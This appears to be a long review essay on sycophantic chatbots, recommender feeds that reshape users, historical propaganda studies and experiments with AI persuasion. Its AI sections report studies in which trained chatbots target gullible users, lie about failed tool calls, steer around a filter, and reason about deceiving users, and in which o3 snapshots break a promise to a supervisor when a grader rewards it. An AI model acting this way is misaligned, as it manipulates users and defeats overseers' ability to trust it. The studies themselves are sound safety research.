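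### From ideal reasoners to people

Chandra and colleagues go too far in treating the trusting user, an ideal reasoner, as an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. She calculates perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial, and a stubborn person who ignored it would never spiral. She also can't consult friends or newspapers, or end the conversation. Real people can do these things, but they may also be lonely or enjoy praise, and some have kept spiralling after they began to suspect flattery. The simulation therefore shows that spirals don't require bad reasoning, but we can't use its spiral rate of one half to predict how many people are at risk.

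Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Their chatbot supplies examples that would be expected if the user's hypothesis were true. A user who treats these examples as a fair sample becomes more confident in the hypothesis but gets no closer to the truth. An experiment with 557 people broadly supported this. They also proved that the average belief across many such users does not change, because users who start with different guesses become more confident in different hypotheses. A survey of average opinion could therefore miss the effect.

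Whether a little sycophancy is harmless depends on whether beliefs fade when nothing reinforces them. In the vaccine simulation, evidence never fades, so even occasional flattery adds up. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) instead assumes that a belief tends to return to where it was before the conversation. Feedback between the chatbot and the user counteracts this tendency, with a strength equal to the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's taste for flattery. For someone with no initial leaning, feedback below a threshold has no lasting effect. Above the threshold, the person settles into a firm belief on one side or the other, and only strong outside evidence can reverse it.

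Ghosh and colleagues' model therefore has a safe level of sycophancy, whereas in Chandra's even the lowest level tested did some harm. Neither team estimated its model's parameters from people's behaviour, so there is no way yet to choose between the models. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) provides some support for the feedback loop that both assume. It fitted statistical models to real chat logs, and the fit was significantly worse when the model left out the chatbot's influence on the user.

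### Learners that change their users

In all of these models, researchers wrote the chatbot's flattery into the equations. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy instead changes with the user's satisfaction. This speeds up the spirals, and sycophancy can emerge even when no one builds it in. Systems that learn from people's reactions can thus influence those people in harmful ways, a problem computer scientists had studied in other systems before chatbots became popular.

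When a company scores a news feed on how accurately it predicts clicks, the feed can improve its score by learning what its users like. Its score can also improve if the users become easier to predict, either because their interests narrow or because the unpredictable ones leave. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call this auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in the data a learner receives that its own behaviour has caused. The change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm helps drivers avoid the crash it predicted. It becomes a problem when designers want a system to get better at predicting people and it raises its score by making them more predictable.

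Krueger and colleagues built a task to test which training methods lead a learner to exploit such opportunities. The task is so simple that a learner able to discover the opportunity could be expected to take it. They called it a unit test, a programmer's term for a small check on a single function. At each step the learner makes predictions, ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, of two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, which are both zero on average. The variance of y₂, meaning its average squared distance from zero, is always 1. The variance of y₁ is sσ², where σ² is a fixed number and s is a hidden switch. The switch is 0 if the learner's previous ŷ₂ was above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The learner's loss is its squared error, so lower is better.

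The honest prediction is zero for both numbers, which gives an expected error of 1 on each if σ² is 1. Setting ŷ₂ just above 0.5 adds about 0.25, the square of 0.5, to the expected error on y₂. But s is then 0 on the next step, so y₁ is certain to be zero and the learner predicts it perfectly.

| Behaviour (with σ² = 1) | Expected error on y₁ | Expected error on y₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prediction | 1 | 1 | 2 |
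| First step with ŷ₂ just above 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Each later step with ŷ₂ just above 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The learner gives up 0.25 now to save 1 on the next step. A feed would do much the same if it showed someone a slightly worse article today that made them easier to predict tomorrow.

Ordinary training does not produce this trick, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, and raising ŷ₂ increases that error. Raising ŷ₂ reduces the error one step later, but the training procedure does not use that reduction to adjust the earlier prediction.

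Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the score. The incentive is hidden from a learner that would not learn the behaviour with any amount of capacity and training. It is revealed to a learner that would learn the behaviour more often than chance if it had enough of both. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way, and it may not do so even when the incentive is revealed.

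### How a training method reveals an incentive

In population-based training, many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals the procedure compares their scores, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as how fast each one learns. Suppose one learner in the unit test happens to have a ŷ₂ above 0.5. Its y₁ becomes easy to predict, so the learner outscores the others and the procedure copies it. Selection therefore rewards the earlier prediction for its later effect, without any learner having to look ahead.

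Learners trained in the ordinary way passed the test, but those in populations often failed it. Failures were more common in large populations, where a lucky outlier is more likely, and with short intervals, which allow more rounds of selection.

The same thing happened in a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next move. The researchers had designed the agents to count only the present reward, so the agents should never have cooperated. Agents trained alone almost never cooperated, but those trained in large populations often did.

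The incentive can also be revealed without selection. Agents trained with Q-learning, a common method, came to favour cooperation in 10 of 30 runs without any population, though only after the researchers specially arranged the starting conditions. An agent that cooperates now usually also cooperated on its previous move, so its current move gets credit for a reward that the previous one earned.

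Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the feed accurate sooner but changed users' interests faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. When the researchers compared learners of equal accuracy, population-based training changed users' interests more only if accuracy was above 60%.

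The researchers built these effects into the simulated users, so the experiment is not evidence of how much real readers change. But it suggests that a company could increase its feed's influence on people by adopting a stronger training method, without changing what the training rewards.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. If a learner makes its users more predictable, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten agents with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

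Context swapping failed in the news feed. It had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed under population-based training, and it hampered learners that trained in the ordinary way. The copies began with identical users who then grew apart, so what a learner picked up from one audience could be wrong for the next. A real company would face this problem from the start, because no two groups of its users are alike.

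### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

The learners in these tests were tiny, some with only one or two adjustable numbers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play users who gave its answers a thumbs up or down. After each batch of conversations, they trained the model towards the answers these users had liked, repeating this until the ratings stopped rising.

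The researchers trained the chatbot on four kinds of simulated conversation. In therapy sessions, it learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, because they liked encouragement. In political discussions, it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views. When users asked it to book a trip and the booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to hint that the trip was a bad idea. When users were undecided about something like taking up smoking, it learned to leave out the risks, because users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards.

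Only the last of these closely resembles the news feed, because in it the chatbot gained by changing what the user did. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting was unrealistic. In the therapy and political conversations, users already held a view and the chatbot only had to match it. Conversations in the main experiments lasted at most two exchanges, and training became unstable when the researchers tried up to ten. The study therefore provides little evidence about influence that builds up over weeks.

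At first, every simulated user was manipulable in this way. The researchers then made most of the therapy users independent people who rewarded good advice, leaving a small share who were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% were manipulable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In one comparison, two users sent almost identical messages, and only a description of the user's character determined which kind of answer the chatbot gave. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

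The chatbot treated the two groups differently because that got the highest ratings from both, although nobody had told it to look for vulnerable people. This kind of targeting requires the people who rate the chatbot to be the same people who talk to it. Paid raters are less exposed because a chatbot usually has no information about them and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

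Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem, as the chatbot trained with 2% manipulable users scored no differently on them from the original model. Adding conventional safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy sessions.

The researchers also had another language model discard conversations that looked harmful before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped, but in the booking conversations it stopped only the most obvious way of pleasing users, which was lying about the tool. The chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

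All the users were simulated, so the study can't show how often real feedback would have these effects. The chatbots were also far weaker than today's, though the same behaviours emerged in models with up to 27 billion weights. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make the manipulation more effective, because the flawed feedback causes it.

The researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered, to see how it justified its behaviour. It nearly always cited the user's well-being, even when it was encouraging drug use, and quite often wrote that it should deceive users for their own good. This may not be evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer. Here, training seems to have pushed the reasoning towards whatever justified the rewarded behaviour.

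### When an incentive becomes a goal

Williams and colleagues' chatbots may have learned a set of habits, or they may have been pursuing approval. As with the user who rewards contradiction, researchers can test this by changing what earns approval and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to models trained to score well with an automated grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Their method is close to the adaptation test, but it changes the model's beliefs about the effects of its actions rather than the effects themselves. Telling the model what the grader rewards is unreliable, because a capable model may suspect that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour. The researchers therefore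 trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that treated the new belief as fact.

A model that learns what the grader likes may reasonably infer that users or developers like the same thing. To rule this out, the researchers taught copies of the model that the parties had conflicting preferences. One copy learned, for example, that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, while another copy learned the reverse. If each copy then leans towards the grader's supposed preference, a tendency to please the leadership can't explain the difference. The researchers checked the method on models that they had trained to please the grader, the leadership or users. It identified the right party in most cases but was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

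They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. Later snapshots sided with the grader more, on average, across 14 coding tests. Results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little between snapshots, so the later ones had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents said.

The clearest result concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse. Early in training, the first copy broke its promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. Late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

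The invented documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it, and the extra training did not reward either copy for keeping or breaking promises. The copies behaved differently because they had different beliefs about what each party wanted. It is reasonable to say that an incentive has become a goal here, because the system changes its behaviour when it learns that something else now earns the reward, without first being rewarded for the new behaviour.

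By this standard, the learners in Krueger and colleagues' prediction test had no goal. If a ŷ₂ above 0.5 suddenly made y₁ harder to predict, they would keep making the same prediction until further training changed them. Whether the chatbots that singled out gullible users had a goal is unknown, because Williams and colleagues did not give them new information about what those users would reward. Having a goal is also a matter of degree. The early o3 snapshot responded a little to beliefs about the grader, and training can strengthen the response. When Højmark and colleagues tested a different model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, it shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

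The evidence on how reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers had to adjust their method extensively to get reliable results, and the invented documents may have changed more than the beliefs they targeted. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks a high grade for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification. The second kind is more relevant to takeover, because it would have no reason to satisfy its graders once they could no longer affect it.

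Getting a high grade on o3's coding tasks did not require changing anyone's beliefs. If the grade were a user's thumbs up, getting it could require changing beliefs, and a reward-seeking chatbot would have a reason to influence its users. However, Højmark and colleagues note that a model may reason about graders when it writes code and still rely on simple habits of pleasing people in ordinary conversation. Their result therefore does not show whether a chatbot that flatters its users is seeking their approval.

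## Evidence from print, broadcasting and social media feeds

Studies of older media can show how easily real people change their minds, which simulations can't. A printed book or a radio transmitter has no goals, and neither does a feed's ranking model between retrainings, so any effect they have on beliefs must come from something else. The source may be the purpose of an author or owner, the selection rule (whatever determines which messages people copy or see), or the form of the medium, such as its reach or whether its audience listens together. Harm that someone intends is misuse, but a selection rule or a medium's form can cause harm that nobody wants.

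### Witch-hunting manuals

Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000. Europeans had already believed in witches for centuries, so the belief alone does not explain why mass trials began when they did. *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) attributes the mass trials to the spread of a new idea, that witches should be hunted.

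Printed manuals carried that idea. The best known is the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"), which the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published in 1486. According to TheCollector's *Inside the Malleus Maleficarum the Book That Fueled Witch Hunts*, the Bishop of Brixen had ordered Kramer to leave the diocese, and Kramer wrote the book to give himself and others like him the authority to persecute witches. In later editions he named another inquisitor as co-author and used a papal bull as the preface, which the pope had not intended.

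Doten-Snitker and colleagues compared the dates of witch-hunting manuals and witch trials in 553 cities between 1400 and 1679. Trials tended to follow new editions of the manuals, and cities were also influenced by what their neighbours did. This fits the view that print spread witch-hunting. But printers may have issued the manuals because interest in witches was already growing, in which case some of the trials would have happened without them.

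### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

The same problem affects most research on media, because people choose what they read and hear. If the listeners of a hateful radio station are hateful, the station may have made them so, or they may have tuned in because they already were. A natural experiment avoids this problem by studying a case where only some people got access to a medium, for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

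Radio reception can depend on accidents of terrain. Suppose that two villages are equally far from a transmitter but a ridge blocks the signal to one of them. If the villages are otherwise alike, people in the blocked village show what people in the other would have done without radio. The comparison fails if the ridge also affects behavior in another way, for example by making the village poorer or harder for a militia to reach. Researchers therefore compare places with similar terrain, wealth and roads, and check whether those places already differed before the broadcasts began.

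*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) used differences in radio reception across Germany to study its elections. From 1930 to early 1933, political news on the radio had an anti-Nazi slant, and access to radio reduced the Nazi share of the vote. The Nazis then took control of the radio. Adena and colleagues found that one month of Nazi broadcasts completely cancelled the earlier effect. Much else happened in Germany that month, including violence against the Nazis' opponents, but that also affected places with poor reception.

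Once the Nazis were in power, their broadcasts helped them recruit party members and led ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities. Anti-Semitic propaganda worked best in places where anti-Semitism had historically been high, and had the opposite effect where it had been low.

The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott, in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), studied RTLM, a Rwandan station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority before and during the genocide of 1994. Rwanda's hills blocked the signal in some villages, so he could compare reception with the number of people prosecuted for violence in each village. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or roughly 10% of the violence. The station's indirect effect on neighbouring villages accounted for more of the militia violence than its direct effect on villages with reception.

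RTLM did not necessarily change what these 51,000 people believed. In an earlier version of the paper, Yanagizawa-Drott pointed out that mass media can also help people coordinate. Someone who already wanted to attack his neighbours might have held back for fear of acting alone, but he would have known from a public broadcast that others were hearing the same call.

The 10% figure is also uncertain, although the station's intentions are not in doubt. People living within range of the signal did not necessarily listen to it, and a later reanalysis argued that what is known about Rwandans' listening habits undermines the estimate. The reanalysis also found that including radio reception did not improve the model's predictions of violence in data not used to fit it.

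### The arrival of Fox News

Researchers can also compare towns that a channel reaches at different times. Between October 1996 and November 2000, cable companies in 20% of American towns added the conservative channel Fox News. *The Fox News effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared how the vote changed between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections in towns with and without the channel. Comparing changes removed the effect of any long-standing Republican lean in the Fox towns. Cable companies might still have favoured towns that were already becoming more Republican, so the study also took account of differences between towns and between districts.

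Republicans gained an extra 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns with Fox News. This is an average over everyone in those towns, most of whom did not watch. To estimate the effect on viewers, one divides the gain by the share of people whom the channel reached and could have persuaded. If 10% of a town starts watching and half of these viewers would have voted Republican anyway, a gain of 0.5 points means that the channel persuaded a tenth of the other half.

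DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News convinced between 3 and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how one counts the audience. An earlier version of the paper estimated 3 to 8%. Fox News also raised turnout, especially in Democratic-leaning districts, so part of the Republican gain probably came from conservatives who would otherwise have stayed at home, rather than from voters who changed sides.

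DellaVigna and Kaplan could not tell whether the effect would last. Sensible viewers who did not yet know that the channel was biased might learn to discount the bias. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) found that the effect grew between 2000 and 2008, as the channel gained viewers and became more conservative. They also relied on an accident, the channel's number in each local cable line-up, because people watch low-numbered channels more. The effect could have grown even if viewers were learning to discount the bias, because the bias itself was increasing.

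### Turning down Facebook's algorithm

Social media companies can run true experiments because they can change one person's feed and leave another's alone. During the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics run such experiments on users who agreed to take part. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. However, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed to evaluate it, as saying that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence. He still considered the studies rigorous.

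Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. After three months, the switch had not significantly changed their political knowledge, how far apart the parties' supporters were on the issues, or their hostility towards the other party (affective polarisation).

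In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether echo chambers make people more extreme. For three months, they reduced the share of posts users saw from friends, pages and groups with similar politics from 54% to 36%. None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed significantly among the 23,377 participants. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another). Iyer describes another experiment that removed all reshared posts from people's feeds and also had no significant effect on polarisation.

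In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid some users $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and compared them with users paid $25 to do so for only one week. Deactivation barely changed polarisation or belief in the election's legitimacy. Leaving Facebook may have made people slightly less likely to vote for Donald Trump, but the effect fell just short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

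The questions about facts are the most relevant to cognitive hazard, because their answers can be right or wrong. People who left Facebook became worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by about 0.10 standard deviations. They became better at telling true claims from circulating misinformation, by about 0.04 standard deviations, but this was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Both effects are small, since college graduates outscored other people by more than 0.5 standard deviations on each test. Facebook seems to have kept its users better informed about current events, while perhaps leading them to believe a few more falsehoods, such as that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast.

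A July 2026 study, also from the 2020 project, filtered people's feeds to remove sources that repeatedly post falsehoods. According to the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), most users had rarely seen such sources, and removing them did not measurably change users' beliefs. The misinformation researcher who wrote the article worried that platforms would use the result to exonerate themselves.

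### Two experiments on X

Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Neither needed the company's cooperation.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a browser extension that rearranged people's feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that had at least four. For a week during the 2024 election campaign, the extension pushed flagged posts far down some users' feeds and inserted extra ones at random positions in other users' feeds. Afterwards, everyone rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

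Users who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer than those whose feeds did not change, and users who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. The margins of error only just excluded zero. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Surveys inside the feed showed changes in anger and sadness, but these had disappeared by the end of the experiment. Nobody measured how long the change in warmth lasted. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

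*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own algorithm in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid nearly 5,000 American users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the study could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

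Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions:

| Measure | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top policy priorities that matched Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
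| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in either direction. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed users more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations, and some users began to follow conservative activists. Those users would keep seeing the activists' posts after returning to the chronological feed. The chronological feeds of people whom the researchers had switched to the algorithm contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

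The comparison between the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off is less reliable than the comparisons within each group, because people had chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and they may also have differed in unmeasured ways. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the difference between the two effects.

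### Why the findings differ

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation can account for much of the disagreement. Most of Meta's participants had used the algorithm for years, so a chronological feed would have drawn on accounts the algorithm had already helped them choose. However, Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings by moving hostile posts down the feed as well as by adding them. Their extension may have succeeded because it moved these posts even when they came from accounts that people already followed.

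The experiments also differed in how much hostility they removed. Reducing posts from like-minded sources on Facebook lowered the share of uncivil posts only from 3.2% to 2.8%, whereas the browser extension cut exposure to hostile political posts by 91%. If hostility is what polarises people, Nyhan and colleagues removed little of the cause. Politics also made up only about 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw, compared with 32% of the posts that Piccardi's participants viewed on X, though the researchers had excluded people whose feeds contained little politics.

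Some attitudes are also harder to change than others. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation or on which party people supported, consistent with the Facebook studies. The opinions that changed were about matters in the news that summer, on which people may not yet have had settled views. A longer experiment does not necessarily find a larger effect, since one week on X measurably affected hostility while three months on Facebook did not. But a short experiment can detect a reaction that soon fades, and none of these experiments can measure the effects of years of prior use.

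The platforms may not have been operating normally either. Facebook made emergency changes after the 2020 election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Guess and colleagues did not account for this. Guess and colleagues were therefore partly comparing a chronological feed with an algorithm that Facebook had adjusted to limit misinformation.

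The results are also closer together than they sound. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 or more, which is almost six years of growth at that rate. They might therefore not have been able to rule out an effect the size of Piccardi's, although their best estimates were much nearer to zero. X's algorithm moved an overall index of political opinions by 0.12. In all these studies, a few weeks of a different feed had at most a small average effect.

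Small effects on individuals could still add up, or grow as people influence each other. An experiment that changes one person's feed can't measure this, because it leaves their friends, newspapers and politicians as they were. In Rwanda, the indirect effects were larger than the direct ones if Yanagizawa-Drott is right, but nobody has shown that the same is true of feeds.

### Purpose, selection and form

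All of these technologies lacked goals, but most of the people using them did not.

| Case | Purpose | Selection rule | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witch-hunting manuals | Kramer wanted authority for persecution | Printers reissue what sells | Identical copies reach distant courts |
| German radio | Anti-Nazi at first, then Nazi | Whoever controls the stations decides | One voice reaches many homes at once |
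| RTLM | To have the Tutsi killed | The station's staff decide | Listeners know that others hear the same call |
| Fox News | A conservative slant | Cable companies pick channels, and viewers pick programmes | News at any hour, for those who want it |
| Facebook and Instagram | Users and advertisers have many different aims | Software ranks posts for each user | Politics appears among posts from friends |
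| X | As on Facebook, though activists are more prominent | Software favours posts that draw reactions | One tap adds an account to the feed for good |

German radio in 1933 shows most clearly how a medium's effect depends on the purpose of whoever controls it. The effect on votes reversed when control of the stations changed, although the transmitters and listeners stayed the same. Radio allowed both sides to reach a wide audience, but it did not determine which side would benefit. The German and Rwandan cases are therefore mainly evidence about the misuse of radio.

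Piccardi and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the selection rule. They changed how people felt by reordering other users' posts, without writing any posts or arguing for any view. X's own algorithm is a less clear case. It could have favoured conservative activists because their posts drew reactions, and earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company. But Gauthier and colleagues accept that the effects may depend on the owner's preferences, and their experiment could not separate the influence of those preferences from that of a neutral rule that promotes popular posts.

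A selection rule does not always explain what a medium does. Martin and Yurukoglu estimated that Fox News would have had the most viewers with a much more centrist slant than it actually had. If the estimate is right, the channel was not merely giving its audience what they wanted, and the gap was due to someone's purpose or someone's mistake about the audience.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a medium's form, which would require giving people the same messages through different media. A change of opinion is also not necessarily harmful. If a voter becomes more conservative after reading X, that is evidence of cognitive hazard only if their beliefs or reasoning got worse, and Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether people became less accurate.

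### Are people hard to persuade?

The small effects fit the view of the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that humans could not have evolved to believe whatever they hear. If listening to others had usually harmed people, they would have stopped listening, and communication would have died out. People must therefore have ways of filtering what they hear, which he calls open vigilance. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh any arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. When these checks fail, people are usually too stubborn rather than too gullible.

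Mercier argues that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. Propaganda and advertising seem to work mainly when they repeat what people already think or give them an excuse for something they already wanted to do.

Much of the evidence suggests that persuasion is difficult. Nazi propaganda backfired in places without a history of anti-Semitism. X's algorithm seems to have affected Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed. Even political advertising, which professionals design to persuade, had minimal overall impact on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, according to a Cato Institute research brief. The brief reports that an extra $1,000 of advertising gained a party at most 30 net votes. Nyhan and colleagues also list the difficulty of persuasion as one possible reason for their results.

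The elections in Germany fit Mercier's account less well. Radio first turned some voters away from the Nazis and then, within a month, won back as many. The earlier and later broadcasts could hardly both have told the same people what they already thought. Mercier could reply that they reached different people, or that the later ones persuaded listeners that the Nazis had already won and resistance was pointless. The study measured votes by area, so it can't show whether either reply is right.

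Even where Mercier is right, open vigilance may not prevent much harm, because it protects people from adopting beliefs that don't fit with what they already think but doesn't stop them from acting on the beliefs they have. People who already believed in witches could start putting their neighbours on trial without becoming more gullible, once they had a procedure and some official approval. The *Malleus* offered both. Likewise, a Rwandan who joined an attack because he had heard that others would do so might have been judging the situation correctly.

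Readers' vigilance is also limited because it applies to claims, and a feed's ranking is not a claim. A reader can doubt an activist's post but can't easily notice that posts from news organisations have become rarer. Similarly, the simulated users of a truthful but selective chatbot could not see which headlines it had left out. And because people test a new claim partly against their existing beliefs, they are most likely to accept a message that agrees with those beliefs.

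## Experiments in which an AI is told to persuade

A radio station sends everyone the same message, and a feed can only choose among posts that other people have written, but a chatbot can answer the exact objection someone has just typed. Researchers have run large experiments to find out how much difference this makes. They give the chatbot its objective, either by telling it what to argue for or by training it to be convincing, so the results show how far a conversation can move people's beliefs but are not evidence of what a chatbot would try to do without that objective.

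### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten messages with the model, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group who had not had a persuasive conversation. An average effect of ten points could mean that everyone moved by ten points, or that one person in five moved by fifty and the rest did not move. It does not measure how many people changed sides.

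Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that it had written. This was not a foregone conclusion, since Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what made some chatbots more persuasive than others:

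| What differed | Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| The developer's later training | GPT-4o from March 2025 against GPT-4o from August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion | Open models with and without a second model to pick their replies | 2.3 |
| Instructions | Telling the model to use facts and evidence, against telling it only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
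| Personalisation | Models with and without information about the user | 0.4 |

The training in the third row used more than 56,000 conversations to teach a second model to predict how much each reply would change the user's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, with 8 billion weights, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Someone without a large budget could therefore build an effective persuader. The method helped much less with models that had already been through a big company's own training.

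Personalisation increased persuasion only slightly, which is surprising because many people had feared that AI would tailor its arguments to each person's weaknesses. Supplying facts worked better than storytelling or appeals to the user's moral values. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects across all the conditions tested.

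The researchers used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of these claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have moved people by an estimated 16 points, or 26 if they disagreed at the start, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

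The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of true ones. If so, the errors were a side effect of an objective that did not include them, and a campaign that wanted only to win votes could misinform people about matters it did not care about.

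### Chatbots in three election campaigns

Opinions about candidates are harder to change than opinions about policies. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Rand and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two to three points out of 100, more than the average political advertisement achieves. The chatbots had more effect on a candidate's opponents than on existing supporters, and were more persuasive when they discussed policy instead of personality. The effect reached double digits in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

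A press report excerpted in Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* gives the results as changes in voting intention. One in 35 people who had not planned to vote for Trump said they would after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, and one in 21 said they would switch to Harris after talking to the pro-Harris one. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, about one in ten participants switched. Participants stated these intentions just after the conversation, and nobody checked how they voted.

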